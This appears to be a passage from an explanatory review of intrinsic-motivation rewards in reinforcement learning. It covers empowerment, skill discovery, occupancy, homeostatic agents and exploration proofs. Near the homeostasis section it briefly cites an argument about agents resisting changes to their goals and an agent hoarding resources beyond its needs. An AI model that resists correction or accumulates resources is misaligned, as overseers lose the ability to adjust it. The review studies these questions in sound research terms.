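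Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. In another grid, a box that the agent could push raised empowerment nearby, because the agent could change the box's position as well as its own. The pushable box had this effect only if the agent could sense it. An immovable box lowered empowerment by blocking the agent's path.

In larger environments, an agent can estimate its control with an inverse dynamics model. Belikov derives the reward

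r = log₂ q(a|s, s′) − log₂ π(a|s)

where q is the probability that the model gives to the action the agent really took. Suppose the agent picks one of four moves at random. If its new position reveals the move, the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. If a strong wind carries it to a random cell whatever it does, the model can only guess, q is ¼ and the reward is 0. The average reward never exceeds the true empowerment, so a poor model underestimates the agent's control.

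### Two switches and a lamp

Looking only one step ahead can miss control completely. Belikov shows this with the logical operation XOR, which works like a lamp with two switches. A robot sets the first switch up or down, then the second. At the end, the lamp lights only if the switches are in different positions.

Setting the first switch changes nothing the robot can observe, so it carries 0 bits. If the robot sets the first switch at random and does not remember its position, setting the second carries 0 bits too, because the lamp lights half the time whether that switch is up or down. The one-step values add up to 0, but two-step empowerment is 1 bit because the two actions together completely determine whether the lamp lights.

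The computation needed to calculate empowerment grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With five actions, there are 3,125 five-step sequences and nearly 9.8 million ten-step ones. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) estimates empowerment from a sample of the sequences instead of trying them all.

A very long horizon also makes the measure useless in a small world. Within 100 steps, an agent could reach any of the maze's 100 cells from any other, so every position would have the same empowerment, log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods too powerful to find any structure in the world.

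### State entropy

A reward for state entropy encourages the agent to spread its visits evenly:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. An agent that divides its time equally among 64 cells has a state entropy of 6 bits, while one that alternates between two cells has 1 bit.

An agent can score high on state entropy and low on empowerment, or the reverse. An agent going round a one-way loop of 64 cells has a state entropy of 6 bits, but its one-step empowerment is 0 because only one next state is possible from each cell. An agent in a small open yard has many options at each step, so it can earn a high empowerment reward without ever leaving the yard.

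With camera images, practical methods measure how isolated an observation is instead of counting visits. One of them, APT, converts each observation into features and uses a reward of roughly

r = ln(1 + d)

where d is the average distance to the nearest stored observations, divided by a typical distance. An isolated observation with d = 3 earns 1.39, while one in a crowd with d = 0.1 earns about 0.10.

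Kutscher and colleagues trained their simulated fruit fly with three rewards of this kind, then counted its turns as it walked on a ball in the dark. With APT, it made about three turns a minute, roughly two-thirds of them to the right. With RE3, which measures distances between features from a random network, it made about 21 a minute, 97% of them to the right. With Proto-RL, it never turned. The same broad aim can therefore produce very different movements in one body. The fly had trained in an arena with smells and obstacles, and the turn counts do not measure how well each policy covered that arena.

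Belikov points out that if designers rescale novelty scores so that every batch of experience has the same spread, tiny differences between nearly identical episodes look large. The agent can then keep earning high rewards while it visits fewer and fewer places.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Skill discovery trains several behaviours at once and rewards the agent for making them different. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a widely used method called DIAYN. Its objective is

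F = I(S; Z) + H(A|S) − I(A; Z|S)

where Z is the number of the skill. The first term is large when the states the agent visits reveal which skill it is using. The other two encourage varied actions and discourage skills that differ only in their actions. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot gripping a cup, where an observer can't tell how hard the robot is squeezing if the cup does not move.

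Training repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a skill number z at random and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. The policy acts, with z as an extra input.
3. A second network, the discriminator, tries to work out z from each state.
4. The policy receives the reward r = log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of picking that skill.

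With 50 equally likely skills, a random guess has q = 0.02 and the reward is 0. If the discriminator is certain and right, the reward is log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. The discriminator and the policy both do better when skills are easy to recognise, so improving one helps the other. A separate reward for random actions keeps each skill varied.

DIAYN produced recognisable movements in several simulated bodies. A two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line.

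Eysenbach and colleagues then took the skill that scored best on a standard task and trained it further with the task reward. With all three bodies, the agent learned the task faster this way than from scratch. The comparison left out the training needed to discover the skills, which is worthwhile only if practice without a task takes few resources or several tasks can share the skills.

The skills can share part of a route. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. Its skills all looked alike in the hallway, which they went down to reach the room, where they could separate. The system also has to keep practising every skill. An earlier method learned which skills to pick and soon used only a handful, because the most varied skills got more practice and improved further. DIAYN avoids this by picking every skill with equal probability.

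But skills can be distinguishable without being usefully different. Belikov describes an agent that is at the centre of a circle and can sense its exact position. It could divide the circle into wedges and assign one to each skill. With eight wedges, a position one centimetre from the centre identifies the skill as well as a position one metre away, so both earn 3 bits. Adding more skills may only make the wedges thinner.

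Eysenbach and colleagues anticipated this problem and included a reward for random actions to address it. Skills that move unpredictably need to stay well apart, or the states they visit will overlap. How far this pushes them apart depends on how much randomness the reward encourages and how precise the sensors are. Even when the skills are varied, the objective doesn't specify when to use each one or how to combine them.

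### The maximum occupancy principle

DIAYN spreads variety over a set of skills. The maximum occupancy principle instead asks a single policy to keep its own future as varied as possible. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

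The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set how much each one counts. With β = 0, the agent is rewarded only for varying its actions. With β above 0, it is also rewarded for unpredictable results. Moreno-Bote and colleagues note that a negative β approximates empowerment, because the agent is then rewarded for predictable results.

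In a large open space with no dangers, the best policy is to move at random. The behaviour becomes more interesting when some moves lead to more future options than others. If α = 1, β = 0 and each action has a certain result, the best policy chooses actions with probability

π(a|s) ∝ exp(γV(s′))

Two moves that lead to equally valuable states are equally likely. With γ = 0.99, a move that leads to a state worth 2 units more than the alternative is about seven times as likely. If the difference is very large, the agent nearly always makes the better move, so a principle that rewards variety can still produce purposeful behaviour.

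### Staying alive without a reward for survival

A dead agent's only option is to stay dead, so its entropy and empowerment are both log₂ 1 = 0. Agents rewarded for either quantity therefore have a reason to avoid death, although neither formula includes a term for it.

Food matters for the same reason. Suppose an agent has nine possible moves while it is alive and uses one unit of energy per step. It has 10 units left, and the nearest food is 10 steps away. With natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, wandering freely until it starves has an occupancy value of about 21. Walking straight to the food adds nothing for 10 steps, but if the agent could then wander forever, the total would be about 199. Later trips for food would lower that total, but walking to the food would still be far better.

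The designer has to supply part of this motive. The energy level must be part of the state, running out of it must remove the agent's options, and the agent must know or learn both facts. The motive also depends on the reward formula. Some algorithms reward randomness relative to a default policy. If the default is to choose among n actions with equal probability, the reward becomes H(A|s) − ln n. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that this removes the preference for states with many options. The highest possible reward is 0 whether the agent has nine moves or one, so dying would not reduce the reward it could get.

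Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the occupancy principle in a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner. The occupancy agent visited all four rooms and headed straight for food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source, even when the researchers made enough of its actions random to match the occupancy agent's survival. An agent that moved only at random starved before it had seen much of the grid.

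In another grid, a simulated mouse could die by starving or by meeting a cat. The occupancy-driven mouse often led the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for each step it stayed alive also led the cat around the obstacle, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise, because its reward gave it no reason to vary a method that worked.

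An empowerment agent that looked five steps ahead also sought food when its energy was low. Otherwise it went to the middle of a room, where it could reach the most cells, and it alternated between the food and the middle of the room indefinitely. When controlling a cart with a pole hinged to it, an empowerment agent kept the pole nearly upright, while an occupancy agent swung it from side to side.

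This comparison somewhat favours occupancy, because the empowerment agents looked only three or five steps ahead and moved to the best state within reach, while the occupancy agents planned over a much longer future. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) also suggests that occupancy agents seem to have goals because of this long horizon.

The horizon also affects how much time agents spend in noisy places. When agents moved at random in one of the four rooms, whatever action they chose, those with a larger β spent more time there. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time there, because they could not reliably reach food from a room where they did not control their movement.

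These agents knew their exact position and energy level. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the idea to agents that have to infer part of their situation. They too switch between looking for food and exploring, depending on their energy and their beliefs about the world.

### Two ants with the same body

Moreno-Bote and colleagues compared two simulated ants that behave differently because repetition affects their rewards differently. The ant rewarded for speed gets the most reward from the fastest running movement, so more training narrows its policy until it only runs. The occupancy-driven ant gets less reward when it repeats one movement, because its actions become more predictable, so it keeps walking, jumping and turning.

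Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared the occupancy-driven ant with one that earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, whatever it did. This comparison is more informative than the one with an ant rewarded for speed, which was always likely to run. They added enough random actions to the survival-rewarded ant's behaviour to match the average lifetime of the occupancy-driven ant. It still spent long periods almost motionless and stayed closer to its starting point, so a reward for survival plus some random noise was not enough to produce the same wandering.

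The designers did not set walking as a goal for the occupancy-driven ant. They ended its run whenever its torso touched the ground or rose above a set height, which gave it an incentive to stay on its feet. When they added an energy level and a source of food, an ant that started far from the food went directly to it and then began to wander.

### Control without a purpose

Belikov uses the formulas to derive four ways for an agent to earn a high empowerment reward while doing nothing useful. Belikov proposes experiments to test some of them but reports no results.

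An agent that can turn a dial to any of 64 positions earns log₂ 64 = 6 bits each time, compared with 2 bits for a step in an open grid. A reward for learning would fade as the dial became familiar, but this reward stays at 6 bits. Belikov compares the agent to a person hooked on a computer game. He thinks no change to the agent is likely to solve the problem, though a limited energy supply might force it to leave the dial.

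A dealer turns over ten cards, each equally likely to be red or black, and a robot writes a note after each one. Belikov compares two rewards for sequences of actions. Both are higher when the notebook reveals what the robot did and when its actions were hard to predict. The first measures predictability before any card appears, so copying the colours earns 10 bits. The second measures it after the robot has seen each card, so copying earns nothing, while writing "red" or "black" at random earns 10 bits. With 32 symbols to choose from, random writing would earn 50 bits.

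Salge and colleagues noticed a related problem in 2013. If an agent senses a record of everything it has done, it can tell every sequence of actions apart wherever it is, so all places seem equally empowering.

If one agent sends a random message and the other answers predictably, for example by repeating it, the first agent completely controls what it receives. With 32 possible messages, this control amounts to 5 bits per exchange. Belikov concludes that both agents could earn the maximum reward by trading arbitrary messages that accomplish nothing.

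**Ever larger actions.** Suppose an action is a number, such as the force of a push, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Its entropy is

h(A) = ½ log₂(2πeσ²)

Doubling σ adds 1 bit of empowerment, so if nothing limits the force, the agent can always earn more by pushing harder. Even with limited force, an agent can have infinite empowerment if it can measure the result perfectly, because it can tell infinitely many pushes apart. Designers usually prevent both problems. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for example, limits the power of the actions and adds noise to the sensors.

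The agent that kept alternating between the middle of a room and the food is the closest experimental evidence for the fixation on a switch. It settled into a narrow routine, but the routine involved moving around rather than operating a device.

Kutscher and colleagues also found narrow routines when they tried four kinds of empowerment reward in the simulated fly. One fly, which was rewarded for increasing its empowerment rather than for having a lot of it, turned right about 500 times a minute. Another never turned, and the other two turned in the same direction at least 98% of the time. Kutscher and colleagues did not test why any of these routines developed, so the results do not confirm Belikov's arguments.

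### Comparing twenty goals with real flies

Kutscher and colleagues chose DIAYN from the 20 objectives based on data from nine real flies. Each fly walked on a small floating ball in the dark for 30 minutes with its head held still. The simulated flies made 50 million decisions in training. The researchers then stopped the learning, put each simulated fly on a virtual ball without vision or smell, and recorded nine runs of 30 minutes.

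The real flies differed greatly in their preference for turning left or right. One made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, while another made 27 left and 543 right. Kutscher and colleagues measured this bias as ln(right turns/left turns), which is 0 for a fly with no preference.

The researchers also compared activity patterns in the simulated fly's network with those in a real fly's brain. In one region of the real brain, the difference in activity between the left and right sides is related to turning, and the sum is related to forward speed. The simulated network has no left and right sides, so the researchers looked for the pair of activity patterns that came closest to showing the same relationships.

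| | Real flies | DIAYN | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per minute | about 14 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Average turning bias | 0.17 | −0.37 | −0.05 |
| Spread of turning bias (standard deviation) | 1.90 | 2.27 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of difference with turning | 0.191 | 0.153 | 0.021 |
| Correlation of sum with forward speed | 0.429 | 0.413 | 0.113 |

DIAYN matched the spread of biases and both correlations fairly well, although its training included no fly recordings. Each of its nine runs used a different skill from start to finish, which helped the runs resemble nine separate flies. This schedule was not enough by itself, since the untrained network and another trained method, CSF, also used it and had much narrower spreads (1.03 for CSF).

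Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a small brain may favour one fairly fixed way of exploring in each fly, so that the variety comes from differences between flies. Each of DIAYN's skills would then correspond to an individual fly. But the biologists who made the recordings attributed part of the bias to small differences in how they had mounted each fly on the ball. To that extent, DIAYN's skills matched differences in mounting rather than differences between the flies themselves.

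The evidence that brain activity predicts turns many seconds ahead also has a simpler possible explanation. If the recordings reveal which fly they came from, much of the prediction could come from knowing which way that fly turns more often. Based on the published counts, always guessing each fly's more common direction would score 61% when left and right turns are weighted equally, compared with 66.5% for the brain recordings.

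DIAYN's network has a similar weakness. It predicted turns with 82.1% accuracy, but the raw readings from the simulated fly's joints and motion reached 79.1%, so most of the information was already in those readings.

The study also does not show that skill discovery in general makes an agent behave like a fly. Of the five other skill-discovery methods, three turned in only one direction. They differed from DIAYN in details such as the number of skills, how long each skill lasted and when the reward arrived. Kutscher and colleagues trained each method only once, so a different random start might have changed the ranking. All the methods also chose from the same seven ready-made behaviours, which rules out any comparison with how flies learn to walk or what they do in the air.

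The results show that an agent can develop some fly-like differences in behaviour and internal activity without a task or any examples from flies, but not that a fly's brain computes anything like DIAYN's reward. Training each method several times would test whether the match is reliable. Remounting the same flies on the ball would show how much of their bias comes from the flies themselves rather than from how they were mounted.

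## Keeping the body's needs in balance

An agent rewarded for control or variety looks for food only because starving would leave it with fewer options. Homeostatic reinforcement learning rewards an agent directly for keeping internal variables, such as energy and temperature, near target values called "set points". The reward falls when a variable is too high, just as it does when the variable is too low.

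### Reward as a drop in need

The standard formulas come from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, who combined Hull's theory of bodily needs with reinforcement learning. If hᵢ is the current level of variable i and hᵢ* is its set point, the homeostatic drive is

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where H stands for all the levels together, and n and m control how steeply the drive grows. With n = m = 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the target. The reward for a meal that changes the levels by K is the resulting drop in drive:

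r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of energy and 1 unit short of salt. Each mouthful of food adds 2 units of energy and 1 of salt.

| | Energy (from set point) | Salt (from set point) | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meal | −4 | −1 | 4.12 | – |
| First mouthful | −2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Second mouthful | 0 | +1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Third mouthful | +2 | +2 | 2.83 | −1.83 |

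The second mouthful takes salt past its set point but still earns a reward, because it also removes the remaining energy shortage. The third takes both past their set points and earns a negative reward. Other needs also affect the reward from food. If the animal were also 6 units short of water, the first mouthful would earn only 0.96. Keramati and Gutkin compare this effect to the way hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals.

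They also prove that seeking this reward keeps the body stable, provided that the agent discounts the future. For rewards at regular steps, the discounted return is

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The agent can't change its starting drive D₀, so the only way to increase the return is to reduce its later drives. Without discounting, the total reward would depend only on the agent's first and last drives. Starving for a week before eating would then be as good as eating promptly.

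An agent that plans for future drives may act before it needs anything. In a 1980 experiment, animals received a signal and then an alcohol injection each day. The alcohol lowered their body temperature, but the drop became smaller over eight days. When the signal came without alcohol, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up at the signal reduced the later deviation from normal temperature.

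The reward is wrong if the agent misjudges a food's effect on its body. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate this effect, K, from taste and smell, because digestion is too slow for them to learn from it which action helped. This could explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. It could also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes like food but contains no energy.

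### A goal that can be satisfied

A homeostatic agent with all its needs met is at its set point and can only lose reward by changing its internal state. Curiosity and empowerment have no set point. A curious agent may run out of things to learn, but it is never penalized for learning too much, and an empowerment agent always prefers more control to less.

Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that, in the original theory of homeostatic reinforcement learning, internal levels stay fixed while the agent does nothing, so it can reach its set point once and never act again. They made the levels drift, as happens in a living body, so the agent has to keep acting.

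An agent whose needs drift has a reason to explore until it has found a reliable source of everything it needs. After that, the reward gives it little reason to look elsewhere. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, therefore regard curiosity as a useful addition that can improve the search for resources, while the homeostatic reward determines what they are worth.

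A homeostatic agent's data may also contain few extreme states. Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from its set point and let it move one unit up or down at a time. The agent didn't know which direction was better, but in a million steps it never went more than 40 units away. Each step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment, which made the agent less likely to repeat it. This protected the agent, but a world model trained on its data would have no examples of states more than 40 units from the set point. The protection also depends on small, reversible steps, and an agent would get no small punishments to warn it before it fell down a staircase.

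Satisfying a need can still require a wide range of skills. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* describes a homeostatic agent that learned to forage, collect water, fight and build shelters in Crafter, the game on which Craftax Classic is based. Crafter makes these activities useful for survival, so the result depends on the game as well as the reward.

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that goals with set points make extreme behaviour less likely. Once an agent has reached its targets, it has little reason to stop people from changing them. This is plausible for an agent that considers only its present needs. But *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that simulated agents planned ahead when resources were sparse, for example by stocking up. An agent that plans for future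 shortages could keep gathering resources long after it has met its present needs.

### Walking to the food

A hungry agent can relieve its hunger only by getting to food, so a reward based only on nutrient levels can lead it to learn to walk. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) tested several homeostatic rewards in agents that controlled their own joints. The reward for reducing drive worked best, and adaptive behaviour emerged without a separate reward for each movement.

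Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, report that earlier agents of this kind learned to walk, navigate and forage according to their internal state. Their own experiment used a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints, in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls. The robot's internal variables were its levels of a red and a blue nutrient, both with a set point of 0. Twenty times a second, the policy received these levels and readings of the robot's body and the nearby food, then set the torque at each joint.

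Each nutrient level normally fell by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball raised the nutrient level for that colour by 0.1. To stay near its set points, the robot had to eat a ball of each colour about every 33 seconds. Without food, it would last about five and a half minutes. The run also ended if overeating pushed any level above 1.

The main reward was 100 times the drop in the squared distance from the set points. A red ball therefore gave a reward of 5 if the red level was −0.3, 0 if it was −0.05, and −1 if it was 0. The robot also received small penalties for leaning and for using torque, so its gait did not come from homeostasis alone.

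Yoshida and colleagues measured how much of each nutrient the robot ate over a long period when only one kind of food was available. Biologists do the same with animals. If the food has the wrong mixture, the animal has to eat too much of one nutrient or too little of another. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of each nutrient, but its food contains twice as much red as blue. The table shows what it would eat under three patterns known from biology, and the metabolism that represents each pattern in the simulation.

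| Pattern | Simulated metabolism | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to both targets | The two levels change separately | 12 | 6 |
| Make the excess equal to the shortage | An excess of one makes up for a shortage of the other | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Ignore one nutrient | The body discards red immediately | 20 | 10 |

The simulated robots reproduced these patterns using the same reward formula but different metabolisms. Changing the weight of each need also changed their long-term diet. The patterns follow almost directly from the metabolisms, which the researchers chose with the biological results in mind, so the match is weak evidence of how real animals weigh their needs. It is more impressive that a policy controlling individual joints could manage the robots' diet over such long periods.

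### Sharing another agent's hunger

A homeostatic agent has no reason to feed another agent, even if it can observe that the other is starving. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, studied what would make it share. Their first test was based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. At each step, one agent could either eat or pass food to a partner that had no other source of it. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step the agent went without food. The run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps.

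In two of the four conditions, the researchers coupled the agents by adding half of the partner's drive to the first agent's own:

D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

| | Own drive only | Coupled drives |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot observe the partner's energy | Rarely shares | Shares often, whether or not the partner needs it |
| Can observe the partner's energy | Rarely shares | Shares more selectively, when the partner is low |

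The difference follows from the reward values. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If the partner's energy is low, passing it food reduces the coupled drive by half the gap between these values, or 1.47. The agent's own 10% risk of becoming low adds only an expected 0.29, so sharing is worthwhile. Without coupling, the agent has no reason to share, because sharing adds the expected 0.29 to its drive without the reduction.

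The partner's death ends the run, but this does not deter an uncoupled agent. If the agent keeps eating, its energy stays high and its drive never changes, so its future rewards are all 0 and it loses no reward when the run ends.

In two larger environments, agents again shared food only when coupled. In one, the agent had to carry food along a five-square corridor. In the other, both agents moved around an open field, where an accident could leave either unable to move until its partner brought food. In one recorded run, a coupled agent fetched food for its immobile partner, which then moved again.

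Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, then removed direct access to the partner's energy level. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression" of five numbers that depended on its internal state. The same fixed network produced both agents' expressions. The first agent trained a decoder to estimate its own state from its own expression, then used the decoder to estimate the partner's state. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the corridor, with 95% confidence intervals from 20 runs.

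| What the agent did with the decoded state | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed it | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Added it to its own drive | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so observation alone helped little or not at all. Adding observation to coupling may have improved survival, but the confidence intervals overlap. Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained decoder to help and have no firm explanation for why it did.

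The agents helped because the researchers had included the partner's needs in the reward. The experiments show that knowing about a need does not create a motive to meet it, but they do not explain where such a motive would come from. The decoder also relied on both agents expressing their states in the same way, so it might misread a partner with a different kind of body.

### The dark-room problem

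Keeping a body steady can also be described as avoiding surprise. Keramati and Gutkin note that the drive can be written as −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of finding the animal in internal state H. A living person's temperature is often near 37 °C and almost never 30 °C, so 30 °C is far more surprising.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends this idea to everything an organism senses. It proposes that organisms keep the surprise of their observations, −ln p(o), low over time. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so the theory uses free energy, which is never lower than surprise:

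F = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|o)) − ln p(o)

Here z is the hidden cause of an observation o, and q(z) is the organism's estimate of that cause. Better perception reduces the first term, which measures the error in the estimate. Action can reduce the second term by changing what the organism observes.

Critics object that the easiest way to avoid surprise would be to find a dark, silent room and stay there, which animals do not do. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, reply that surprise depends on what an organism expects. Evolution has shaped animals to expect food, warmth and a changing world, so an empty dark room surprises them even though the next moment of darkness is easy to predict. Yoshida and Man's agents have a drive that measures surprise in this way. The designers gave high energy a probability of 0.95, so running low on energy raises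 an agent's surprise from 0.05 to 3.00, whatever its surroundings.

This is a good answer for a room without food, but a weaker one for the room Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe, which has food and water and so meets the animal's bodily expectations. Friston, Thornton and Clark can say that the animal also expects variety, but then this expectation explains why it leaves. The same principle would fit an animal that stayed, if it expected darkness. To predict which animals will leave, researchers would need to measure the animals' expectations separately from the behaviour they want to explain.

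The reply also requires some of the agent's expectations to stay fixed as it learns. An ordinary world model trained in a dark room would soon predict darkness, so darkness would no longer be surprising. Yoshida and Man avoided this by fixing the probabilities by hand, which is another way to choose a set point. With fixed expectations, minimising surprise need not lead the agent to a dark room, but a designer still has to decide what those expectations are.

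Robohub's *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* argues that video games may need a reward for novelty because little happens unless the agent acts, whereas nature is disruptive enough that preserving a body or a home can require complicated behaviour. This defence of stability as a goal depends on the environment, and an agent in a quiet simulator could still do nothing.

### Making actions cost energy

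Belikov proposes to use bodily needs against the fixation on controllable objects, such as the dial with 64 positions. In this proposal the intrinsic reward stays the same, but every action uses energy and only food restores it:

e′ = e − c(a) + food

Here e is the energy level, which stays between 0 and a maximum, and c(a) is the cost of action a. A tired body carries out a weaker and less accurate version of the action that the policy chose:

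a_effective = m(e)a + σ(e)ε

As energy runs out, the strength m falls and the noise σ grows. The term ε is a random number. One suggested formula for the noise is −ln(e/e_max), capped at a maximum value, where e is the current energy and e_max is full energy. This gives 0 at full energy, 0.69 at half and 2.3 at a tenth.

An empowerment agent gets no direct reward for food, but it should still look for it because exhaustion reduces its control. For example, if tiredness made the 64-position dial stop at random anywhere within a span of eight positions, the reward for turning it would fall from 6 bits to log₂(64/8) = 3 bits.

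Belikov plans to test this with simulated predators and prey, but has not reported results. The tests would add a controllable toy, a noisy TV or a communication channel, then measure the agents' energy, how much of the area they cover and how long they spend on the toys. Other runs would remove the effects of low energy. Some would replace the prey with stationary food, because an agent might chase moving prey for reasons unrelated to hunger.

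The need to eat could interrupt a fixation without giving the agent anything new to do, especially if food is easy to find. An agent fixated on a dial may eat and then go back to it. The empowerment agent that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested settled into a narrow routine despite its limited energy supply. Scarce or moving food might work better because the agent would have to travel or learn to catch it.

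The proposal could backfire if the agent is rewarded for prediction error. Low energy makes the agent's own movements harder to predict, so a tired agent might earn more reward than a rested one and have a reason to stay exhausted. This would be a form of the noisy-TV problem, with the agent's unsteady body as the source of noise.

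## A case where maximising the reward gives worse exploration

When an agent with an intrinsic goal explores badly in an experiment, the cause may be its reward, or training may have failed to find the policy that earns the most reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) rule out the second cause by calculating which policies earn the most in a small imaginary environment, without training an agent. For several well-known rewards, they prove that every one of these policies explores worse than another policy available to the agent.

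### The alarm environment

A machine has an alarm that rings either once, after an unknown delay, or never. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes:

- In inspection mode, the display shows once whether the alarm will ever ring, then goes blank.
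- In play mode, the display never gives that answer but stays on. One button makes it show the digit 0 and another the digit 1, in one of two colours picked by a coin toss.

From then on, display steps alternate with alarm steps. At an alarm step, the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing, whichever mode it chose. The agent knows all these rules in advance, including the coin toss, so it can't learn anything from the lively display.

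### Comparing what two policies find out

Viteri and colleagues count one policy as exploring at least as well as another if its history can replace the other's. They test this with a decoder, a program that receives the first agent's history and must produce histories with the same probabilities as those of a second agent that started afresh with the same machine. The decoder can use random numbers but is not told whether or when the alarm will ring. The first agent has unlimited time to collect its history. If decoding works in only one direction, the policy whose history can replace the other's explores strictly better.

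An inspecting agent's history is easy to decode into a playing agent's history. The decoder generates button presses from the playing agent's policy, chooses the colours at random with equal probability, and copies the alarm readings.

The reverse fails because the decoder has to supply the answer that inspection would have revealed. Suppose a playing agent has heard no alarm so far. Its history looks the same whether the alarm will ring later or never, so the decoder must answer "it will ring" with the same probability p in both cases. Let s be the chance that the agent inspects. When it does inspect, the decoder copies the answer and makes no mistake. Its overall chance of a wrong answer is therefore

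- (1 − s)p if the alarm never rings
- (1 − s)(1 − p) if the alarm rings later.

These add up to 1 − s, so the larger is at least half of that. A fair guess, p = ½, makes them equal, and the smallest possible worst-case error is

(1 − s)/2

The error is 0 for an agent that always inspects, 0.1 for one that inspects 80% of the time, and 0.5 for one that never does.

Waiting does not reduce this error, because the test measures the worst case and a longer delay is always possible. This standard is demanding, since by the agent's own probabilities the chance that the alarm is still to ring after ten silent alarm steps is only 1 in 1,025. Someone who cares about average accuracy could say that an agent that plays and is patient loses little except time. But the next three rewards would favour playing even if the agent could never hear the alarm, in which case it would learn nothing.

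### Three rewards that favour the display

With a count-based reward, the agent earns 1/√(N + 1) for an observation it has seen N times before. There are four possible observations, one for each combination of digit and colour, and a blank display or silent alarm counts as one of them. Seeing the same observation n times earns about 2√n in total, so the agent earns more by seeing a mix of observations. An agent that inspects sees the blank all but at most two times, and earns at most about 65 over 1,000 steps. An agent that plays and always presses the button for 1 earns at least 85. Viteri and colleagues prove that in any run of 64 steps or more, every policy with the highest expected total skips inspection.

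The **surprise** reward is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the agent assigned to what it observed. The table shows the average reward in bits, calculated before the run begins.

| Step | Inspecting | Playing |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 2 | 2 |
| First display step | 0 | 1 |
| First alarm step | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Second display step | 0 | 1 |
| Second alarm step | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The first action earns 2 bits in either mode, one for the digit and one for the colour. In inspection mode the digit gives the answer about the alarm, while in play mode it is random. The agent therefore earns the same reward for learning the most useful fact in the environment as for seeing a random digit.

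After that, a playing agent earns 1 bit from the colour at every display step, while an inspecting agent earns nothing from its blank display. The playing agent also earns more at the alarm steps, because it didn't see the answer and is less certain what will happen. With a discount factor of 0.99, the display steps alone give about 50 bits, although there are only 2 bits to learn about the alarm. Every policy that maximises this reward skips inspection, whatever the discount factor.

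**Empowerment.** In play mode the agent's choice of button determines the digit, which gives it 1 bit of control at each display step. It has no control over the alarm, and in inspection mode its buttons do nothing. Its average empowerment is (1 − s)/2 bits per step, the same formula as the error, so the policies that maximise empowerment are the ones with the largest error. Measuring control further ahead makes no difference. The proof covers empowerment over a single future observation, so measuring control over a series of observations might give a different result.

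### When a reward for information works

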